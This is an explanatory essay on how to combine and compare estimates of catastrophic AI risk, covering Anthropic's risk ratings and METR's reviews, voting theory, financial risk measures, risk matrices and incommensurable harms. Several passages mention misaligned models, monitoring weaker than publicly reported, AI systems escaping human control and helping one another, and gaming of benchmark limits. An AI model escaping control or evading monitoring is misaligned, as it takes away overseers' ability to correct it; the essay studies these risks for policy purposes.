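This answers part of the criticism, since the report at least covers a danger that its tests may have missed. But the same phrases can describe very different risks unless a company defines each one as a range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent. If they mean 0.5 and 80 per cent, it is 0.1 per cent. Under most limits that people might set, those two results would lead to very different decisions.

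Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". Readers can tell that the company considers the risk higher, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic also raised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The earlier rating had relied partly on that classifier, and nobody at the company had noticed the gap.

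### METR's review of a "low" risk

An estimate can be the best available and still deserve little confidence. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

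The second criticism matters most for anyone who wants to use the rating as a verdict. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If an assessment returns "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but only 5 per cent of the time when it is high, a "low" result reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. If the assessment instead returns "low" 60 per cent of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent. The published rating is the same in both cases. A limit on risk should therefore come with a requirement to show how often the assessment would miss a dangerous model, for instance by testing it on models with deliberately hidden flaws.

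METR's reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The estimate may therefore not hold for the next model, whereas one based on proven safeguards might last longer. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

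Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR has reached similar judgments about the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for that risk. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold should take effect while the risk is still low. Applying the threshold doesn't require knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe, but deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable depends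 on that probability and on how reliable the evidence for it is.

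## Adding different hazards into one total

Even a reliable estimate of one hazard leaves out the others. A model that helps with cyberattacks may also help with biological weapons or escape its developer's control, so a single safety margin has to combine all these hazards into one number.

### The expected-utility theorem

The best formal argument that one number can do this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns a person choosing between gambles, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. The person's preferences must meet four conditions:

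- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some philosophers reject this condition for very different kinds of harm.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y is better than Z but worse than X, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a person who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.

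Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity lets us put different hazards on one scale. Suppose an official scores no harm as 0 and a pandemic that kills a million people as 1. If the official considers a week-long national blackout exactly as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic, the blackout scores 0.001. A second official might consider it as bad as a 1 in 100 chance and score it 0.01. The table applies both scores to two models, with all figures in ten-thousandths.

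| | Chance of pandemic | Chance of blackout | First official's total | Second official's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 200 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Model Y | 2 | 10 | 2.01 | 2.1 |

Each official has a consistent number for the danger, but the first considers Y more dangerous and the second considers X more dangerous. The theorem doesn't determine whose preferences to use or what the probabilities are. If X's chance of causing a pandemic is really 3 in 10,000, the first official's total for X rises to 3.2, and both officials then consider X worse. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices, but those probabilities are that person's beliefs and may be wrong.

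The theorem also does not imply that the number is a sum of scores for separate hazards. A pandemic during a blackout might be far worse than the sum of their two scores would indicate.

### Sums, maximums and separate limits

Developers usually have test scores, not utilities. Suppose testers score two models from 0 to 1 on three hazards.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Mean | Maximum |
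|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

B is riskier by the mean, but A is riskier by the maximum. The better rule depends on what the scores represent. If they were the probabilities of three independent catastrophes, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B, but the chance of at least one would be 92 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B. The expected number is the right measure if each catastrophe adds the same harm, but the chance of at least one is better if the first would be so bad that a second hardly mattered.

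Changing a scale can also reverse the result. If testers report the biological score on a scale from 0 to 2, A's sum becomes 2.0 and B's 1.6, so A now ranks as riskier, although neither model has changed. Doubling the scale has the same effect as doubling the weight of that hazard, and any weight above 1.2 gives A the higher sum. Rescaling can also reverse a ranking based on the maximum. On a biological scale from 0 to 0.3, A's highest score would be 0.27 and B's would still be 0.4, so B would rank as riskier.

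Separate limits avoid this problem. With a limit of 0.5 on each hazard, A fails and B passes. If testers double the biological scale, they also double its limit, so A still fails, with a score of 1.8 against a limit of 1.0. Someone still has to choose each limit, but without deciding how much cyber risk offsets a given amount of biological risk. However, separate limits don't fully rank the models. If the limit were 0.3, both models would fail, and the rule would not show which was worse. With a limit of 0.5, a model that scored 0.49 on all three hazards would pass, while one that scored 0.51 on one hazard and 0 on the others would fail.

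A limit on the mean is also easier to game, because a developer can work on whichever score is easiest to change. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses developers who train their models for particular benchmark tasks, and gives each task its own level of effort to manipulate. If the limit on the mean were 0.35, A's developer could meet it by cutting the cyber score from 0.1 to 0.04 and leaving the biological score at 0.9.

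The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies overall and in six domains on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. If the domains counted equally, a company with five As and an F in existential safety would average 3.3, a B+. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads in five of the six domains, so it would probably stay first under most weightings of the domains.

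### Arrow's theorem

A regulator could try to avoid choosing scales by using only rankings. Each test would rank the models, and the regulator would combine the rankings like votes. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking from every possible combination of votes.
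- If all voters rank A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

The theorem applies to criteria as well as voters, provided that the rule uses only rankings and has to work for every combination of them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, they compared three models on accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Majority voting across the three measures therefore produces a cycle. Searching through different models and measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

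Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles but breaks the third condition. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. Because Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model had changed. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

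One way around Arrow's theorem is to use criteria that agree to some extent. Suppose the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each criterion has a best point and models score worse the further they are from it. Majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking if the number of criteria is odd. Gordienko and colleagues examined nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, and found that majority voting was consistent in 94 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. Cycles therefore exist in most subjects but are uncommon in any one comparison. With three measures, voting was always consistent when all three measured accuracy, and consistent 81 per cent of the time when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. If voting produces no consistent ranking and no overall winner, they recommend a shortlist of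 models that each beat every model outside it.

The other way is to use scores on comparable scales, which Arrow's theorem does not rule out because it covers only rules based on rankings. If every hazard score is a number of expected deaths, a regulator can add the scores, and a new model does not affect the totals of the old ones. The two officials' utilities are not comparable in this way, because each scale has an arbitrary unit, and somebody would have to decide how much one official's unit counts against the other's.

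### Diversity and stability

Even when a benchmark averages numerical scores, its ranking can be fragile. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count how often each model beats the others. They measured diversity by how much the ranking of the models varied from task to task, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones.

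For the benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order, so it works like giving the task less weight. An algorithm then searched for the mix of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that swapped places, and 0.77 with the largest move by a single model. For the benchmarks that count wins, they added lower-ranked models instead and found weaker correlations of 0.61 and 0.50.

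| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that swapped | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

These figures are close to worst cases, because the algorithm searched for changes that would disrupt the rankings. But even with milder changes, where every task in OpenLLM had to keep at least half its original answers, 13 per cent of model pairs could swap places, and one model could move by 45 per cent of the ranking.

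The same trade-off would affect an index of AI hazards. If all the hazard tests ranked models in the same order, one test would be enough to rank them. An index is most useful when the tests disagree, but that is also when its ranking depends most on the weights.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks measure their losses in money, so they have a common unit, but they can still go wrong when they combine risks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have:

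- If one portfolio never does worse than another, its risk is no higher.
- Doubling every holding doubles the risk.
- Adding 10 in cash reduces the risk by 10.
- The risk of two portfolios together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

Value at risk, which banking regulators adopted in the 1990s, lacks the fourth property. At the 95 per cent level, it is the smallest amount for which losses have at least a 95 per cent chance of staying at or below that amount. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4 per cent chance of losing 100. Each has a value at risk of 0, because it has a 96 per cent chance of no loss. But the chance that at least one loses 100 is 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup> = 7.84 per cent, so the two together have a value at risk of 100.

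A developer could make the same mistake with a rule that no hazard may have more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two independent hazards at 4 per cent would each pass, but together they would have a nearly 8 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) recommend it as a replacement. For one loan, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 4 per cent of cases in which it loses 100 and another 1 per cent in which it loses nothing, so the average is 80. For two independent loans, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 0.16 per cent of cases in which both default and another 4.84 per cent in which exactly one defaults. The average is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding the two loans' separate averages.

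| | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two loans that always default together | 0 | 160 |

The last row shows a worse failure of value at risk. Loans that always default together are more dangerous than independent ones, because a single event can cost 200. But the chance of any loss is only 4 per cent, so their value at risk is 0. Value at risk also does not depend on the size of losses beyond its cut-off. If a single loan could lose a million instead of 100, its value at risk would still be 0, while its expected shortfall would be 800,000.

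The average must cover exactly the worst 5 per cent. A simpler formula averages all losses at or above the value at risk. It gives 4 for one loan and about 102 for two independent ones, so it is not subadditive either. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* proves that the correct version is subadditive even when the loss distribution has jumps, as it does here.

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) defended value at risk in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*. They showed that it is subadditive for large losses on most financial assets, and found almost no violations when they simulated such assets. The exceptions are assets that hardly move most of the time but occasionally lose a lot, such as a fixed exchange rate before a devaluation or a risky bond that either pays or defaults. Catastrophes from AI would probably resemble these exceptions, with years of little harm and then a very large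 loss, so this defence of value at risk doesn't apply well to them. Expected shortfall would be better in principle, but it requires an estimate of how bad the rare cases are, and Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that it is harder to check against actual results.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such estimates by using a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Analysts place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the hazard's priority. Green usually means the hazard is acceptable, yellow means it should be watched, and red means it must be reduced.

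Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what the risk analyst Tony Cox proved about coloured risk matrices. Cox measured risk as probability times severity, each from 0 to 1, and set three conditions. Every red hazard must have a higher risk than every green one. A hazard must not go straight from green to red when its probability and severity rise gradually. As far as possible, cells that contain equal risks must have the same colour, at least for red and green.

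Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. Even this matrix ranks some hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.9 is green, although its risk is 0.27. A hazard with 0.35 for both probability and severity is yellow, although its risk is only 0.12. These errors occur because lines of equal risk are curved, while the borders of cells are straight.

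The errors can be systematic when severe hazards are also rarer, as they often are. Suppose a two-by-two matrix rates a hazard low if its probability and severity are both below 0.5, and medium if only one of them is above 0.5. If the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, then every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk (probability times severity) than every hazard rated low, so choosing priorities at random would be better than using the matrix. For example, a hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low and has a risk of 0.14, while one with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium and has a risk of 0.065.

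Matrices also give no way to add hazards. Four hazards like the green one above have a combined risk of 1.08, more than any single red hazard can have, but the matrix shows four greens. Some organisations turn the categories into numbers and combine those. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that such a score has all the problems of the categories, because a 4 on a scale of ranks isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The sum of grades in the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 has the same weakness.

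In practice, risk matrices are often worse than they have to be. JPT, an oil industry magazine, describes a review in which most papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. But matrices can still be useful for issuing warnings. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) developed a coherent way to do this at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, and a consistent way to evaluate the warnings. Forecasters can compare their warnings with the weather that follows, so they can find and correct a bad matrix. AI developers would have few catastrophes, if any, to check their matrices against.

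### Hazards that share a cause

Expected harms can be added even when the events are related, as long as one event does not make another worse. AI hazards may not meet that condition. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent yearly chance of enabling an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, and a 1 per cent yearly chance of enabling a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 1,000. If both happen at once, 30,000 people die rather than 11,000, because the hospitals cannot treat the sick.

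An analyst who assesses the hazards separately gets 100 + 10 = 110 expected deaths a year. This is close to the true figure of about 112 if the events are independent. But both might have the same cause, such as a thief who steals the model and removes its safeguards. If they always happen together, the expected toll is 0.01 × 30,000 = 300 deaths a year, almost three times the analyst's total.

Acerbi and Tasche note that the risks of two portfolios add up in full only when the same events can trigger both. For financial losses, the sum of the separate expected shortfalls is therefore a safe upper limit on the combined risk, but this fails in the hospital example because the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. A developer would have to assess combinations of hazards directly, and their number grows quickly. Ten hazards have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

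### Small increases by many developers

Totals can also mislead when each developer assesses only its own models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models. For example, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce it publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

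If criminals can already use an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second one may be burdensome and prevent little harm. But Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for the total risk to stay the same. Criminals must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is doubtful, because models have different strengths. Suppose one model can help with the first two steps of a four-step attack and another with the last two. Neither would enable the whole attack when tested separately.

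Other hazards grow with the number of models or users. Harmful medical advice reaches more people if a second company relaxes its safeguards. Each additional risky model also raises the chance that one will escape human control, and one escaped model might help another.

Small increases also compound. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the total risk by 5 per cent, measured from a baseline that includes the models already released. If ten developers release three models each, all 30 can comply while the total risk rises to 1.05<sup>30</sup>, or 4.3 times its original level. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards collectively.

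If the baseline were fixed, for example at the risk in 2023, the increases would not compound, but they would still add up. Thirty models that each added 5 per cent of the 2023 level would raise the risk to 2.5 times that level. To limit the total, a regulator would have to set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it among the developers, without knowing how many models they will release.

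## Harms without a common unit

A limit on total risk needs a unit of measurement. Expected deaths work fairly well for epidemics and explosions, but badly for a lasting loss of human control over AI, which might kill nobody at first and still leave people unable to decide their own future. Philosophers disagree about whether any unit could cover both kinds of harm.

### The small-improvement argument

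Two things are incommensurable if they have no common unit for comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a weak form, in which people can rank two things but cannot say how far apart they are, from a strong form, in which people cannot rank them because neither is better and they are not equally good. Even the weak form rules out a scalar safety margin, because such a margin is supposed to express a distance.

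The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example of the strong form. Someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but Raz judged that it does not.

Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, named this the small-improvement argument. It also applies to hazards. Suppose that in outcome A an engineered disease kills 50 million people and the world then recovers. In outcome B, AI systems take lasting control of governments and the economy, and nobody dies.

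1. An official judges that A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is the same epidemic with 1,000 fewer deaths, so it is better than A.
3. The official judges that A+ is still not better than B, because 1,000 lives out of 50 million do not settle the comparison.
4. If A and B were equally bad, anything better than A would also be better than B, including A+. Since A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally bad.

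No scale that gives each outcome one number can reproduce these judgments, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The expected-utility theorem does not help, since it assumes that a person can rank any two options.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Critics mostly attack the first and third steps, which depend on people's intuitions about the comparison. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) describes three common reactions to such cases and adds a fourth.

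Some philosophers think that one outcome is worse, or the two are equally bad, but the official cannot tell which. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reach a similar conclusion from the logic of language. They argue that whenever an adjective such as "good" or "flat" applies to two things, one must be at least as good, or as flat, as the other, and that people rely on this rule in inferences that seem plainly valid. Carlson and Risberg (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that depend on the further principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first must be better.

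Others, including John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Worse than" may have borderline cases too, in which it is neither true nor false that A is worse than B. This explanation needs few new assumptions, since everyone accepts that words can be vague. But Broome's main argument for it relies on a principle that other philosophers have challenged with many counterexamples.

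A third group, including Raz, takes the judgments at face value and concludes that no comparison exists. Chang thinks this goes too far, and proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to a sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor, and a small difference in one respect should not make a comparison impossible, so he is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, suspects that this reasoning resembles the paradox in which a heap of sand always remains a heap after one grain is removed.

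The explanations have different consequences for a regulator. If the explanation is ignorance, a correct exchange rate between deaths and loss of control exists, and further thought might narrow the estimate. If it is vagueness, a range of rates is acceptable. Chang doubts that standard utility functions could represent reasonable preferences at all if the explanation is parity.

Many safeguards can still be compared without a single agreed rate. Suppose an official would accept treating a lasting loss of control as equivalent to any number of deaths from 10 million to 1 billion. A safeguard that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is then worth as much as preventing between 10,000 and 1 million expected deaths. It is better than a safeguard that prevents 5,000 expected deaths and worse than one that prevents 2 million. The official cannot rank it against a safeguard that prevents a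 number between 10,000 and 1 million.

Inside the range, the official may choose either option, but a series of such choices can leave her with something worse than she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a musician who switches to a legal career and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first, though neither switch is to something worse than what she gives up. In the same way, a regulator might exchange a strict rule on biological risk for a strict rule on loss of control, and later exchange that for a weaker rule on biological risk. Broome's remedy is that a person who has rejected an option should also reject anything worse than it, unless she openly disowns the earlier choice. A regulator could apply this by recording the rules it has given up and refusing weaker versions of them.

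### Dread and expected deaths

Ordinary people compare unlike hazards all the time, and they consider more than deaths. For *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of an association called the Active Club, and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Respondents gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so an item they judged 20 times as risky got a 200.

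The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The experts considered it much less risky than the other groups did, and considered surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier. For the 25 items with an estimate of annual deaths, the experts' ratings matched those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

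Part of the gap was about facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over 25 per cent expected at least 100,000 deaths. A reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and that the odds of such an accident in the next year were about 1 in 2 million.

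The rest of the gap was about what should count. Respondents also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether it is familiar, and whether they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of all nine. Slovic and colleagues could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

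A person may prefer a familiar danger to an imposed and poorly understood one even when both have the same death toll. Better information can correct a mistaken death toll, but this preference is not an arithmetical mistake. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives weight to such concerns. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, domestic and other gas use killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, below the level of risk that regulators often regard as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the people at risk were often young tenants.

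Like nuclear power, loss of control over AI is unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, so the public would probably dread it too. Experts who rank AI hazards may therefore order them differently from the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the likelihood of different degrees of harm from each of many risks over five years. Such a survey can improve the estimates, but a government would still have to judge how much weight the public's dread deserves.

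### One accident or a thousand

Some regulators build an aversion to disasters into their limits. They use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often per year accidents kill at least *n* people, for every value of *n*. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual form of the limit:

frequency of accidents with at least *n* deaths ≤ *C*/*n*<sup>α</sup>

*C* sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how quickly it tightens as the toll rises. The Netherlands uses a *C* of 0.001 and an α of 2 for major industrial installations. The table compares this limit with one that has the same *C* but an α of 1.

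| Deaths in one accident, at least | Limit per year, α = 1 | Limit per year, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

With an α of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and with an α of 2, a hundred times as rare. The limit with an α of 2 therefore treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one each. The textbook attributes this to public aversion to large losses of life. A disaster can also do harm not included in the death toll, for instance by destroying a whole community or overwhelming its hospitals.

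The objection is that disaster aversion leads to more deaths. Suppose one measure removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and another measure at the same price prevents three deaths in separate accidents. The first saves one expected life and the second saves three. A regulator who chooses the first accepts two more expected deaths to avoid a possible disaster. Britain's regulator, HSE, came to share some of these doubts. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on chemical sites, told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because researchers had questioned giving explicit extra weight to accidents that kill many people.

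Dutch flood experts proposed a formula that includes aversion to large accidents in a single measure of risk. It adds *k* standard deviations to the expected number of deaths per year, with a suggested *k* of 3. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths both have an expected value of 0.01 deaths, but the formula gives them 0.31 and 3.01. If *k* were 0, they would be equal. The formula does produce a single number, but that number depends largely on *k*, which no one can determine from accident records.

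Some of these values come from past decisions instead. HSE proposes that an accident killing at least 50 people is intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It took this limit from the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The Dutch line allows the same toll only once in 2.5 million years, making it 500 times as strict. The two limits have different legal roles, since Dutch authorities may exceed their line if they justify it. Even so, a gap that large reflects more than a difference in calculation.

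HSE warns that its limit may not suit even a burst dam or a stadium crush. The Dutch line would allow an AI catastrophe that kills a million people at a frequency of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, a figure that no developer could support with evidence.

### The case for a common unit

People with limited budgets trade harms against each other whether or not they say so. Suppose an AI developer pays $50 million for a safeguard against biological misuse that prevents five expected deaths, and turns down a $10 million safeguard against cyberattacks that would also have prevented five. It has paid $10 million per death prevented for the first safeguard and refused to pay $2 million per death prevented for the second. If it could find more safeguards like the second, the same $50 million would prevent 25 deaths. A developer that refuses to measure the two hazards in one unit still makes this trade,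 but it is less likely to notice that its money could have prevented 20 more deaths.

Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies across American society in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected 587 estimates of the cost of saving one year of life. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

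| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, $100 million would save about 5,300 life-years if spent on medicine and 36 if spent on toxin control. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham calculated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the money to the most cost-effective ones.

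Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious problems with that claim. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, 79 had never taken effect, so nobody could move the money to hospitals. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure in the original list, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year. The studies also left out every benefit except quantified human lives, which is a large omission for environmental rules. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily, but Heinzerling considered this implausible for measures that cost so much.

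Her criticism greatly weakens the figure of 60,200 lives, but it weakens the case for a common unit less. Agencies had often rejected the expensive measures because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, so they were already making the comparison that Tengs and Graham recommended. The omitted benefits are a reason to measure more effects, though someone would then have to decide how many life-years a healthy river is worth.

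Governments use the value of a statistical life to compare lives with money. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. It is not a measure of what any particular person is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay £16.50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one expected death, which was roughly HSE's figure in 2008.

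The result depends as much on how harms are valued as on the arithmetic. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes, of which 24 put a dollar value on lives. Fifteen of the 24 valued a life by the earnings a person would lose by dying early. By that method, preventing the death of a pensioner who no longer earns anything has almost no value, although the pensioner might pay a lot to avoid dying.

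Climate policy already uses a common unit for very different gases. The global warming potential of a gas is the heat that a tonne of it traps, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but most of it breaks down within a few decades, whereas much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. One tonne of methane therefore counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but fewer than 30 over 100 years. A government that can avoid emitting either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide should avoid the methane if it looks 20 years ahead and the carbon dioxide if it looks 100 years ahead. Physics does not determine which period to use. The unit works because governments agreed on a convention, usually 100 years.

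AI hazards raise the same difficulty. An epidemic does most of its damage within a few years, while a lasting loss of control could continue for centuries. A severity scale that counted only harm in the next five years would make the epidemic look worse, but counting a much longer period could reverse the order. These hazards are also harder to compare than greenhouse gases, which all trap heat, because they have no comparable effect in common.

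The case for a common unit is therefore strongest when the harms are of the same kind. People who disagree about how bad a loss of control would be can still agree that a developer paying five times as much to prevent a death in one area as in another could save more lives with the same money. Stating an exchange rate between different kinds of harm has a smaller benefit, which is that outsiders can see the rate, object to it and check whether the rate they prefer would change the decision.

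### Dominance and separate limits

Dominance is the most cautious way to compare models without an exchange rate between harms. It counts one model as safer than another only if it is at least as safe on every hazard and safer on at least one. This rule often cannot rank two models. If their results on different hazards were unrelated and never tied, one would dominate the other half the time with two hazards, about 6 per cent of the time with five, and about 0.2 per cent with ten. In reality, dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so dominance can rank models more often, but it usually ranks the weaker model as safer. That does not help a developer decide whether the stronger one is safe enough.

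The wording of the rule also matters. In *Parity and Pareto*, the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that replacing "at least as good" with "not worse" produces contradictions when some outcomes are on a par. For example, suppose that an epidemic and a loss of control are on a par, and that a slightly milder version of either does not change this. Two countries face these four options:

| Option | First country | Second country |
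|---|---|---|
| W | Milder epidemic | Loss of control |
| X | Epidemic | Milder epidemic |
| Y | Milder loss of control | Epidemic |
| Z | Loss of control | Milder loss of control |

W is better than X for the first country and not worse for the second, so the looser rule ranks W above X. It likewise ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W, which is a cycle. The stricter rule does not rank any of these pairs.

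Separate limits give an answer more often, because a system only has to pass each one. Dutch flood experts calculate three acceptable chances of flooding, based on the risk to each individual, the risk of many deaths at once, and the economic cost, and then apply the strictest. For example, if nobody may face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of drowning, and a flood kills a tenth of the people exposed to it, the individual limit allows the dikes to fail at most once in 10,000 years. In areas where a flood would kill many people, the limit on mass deaths is usually stricter.

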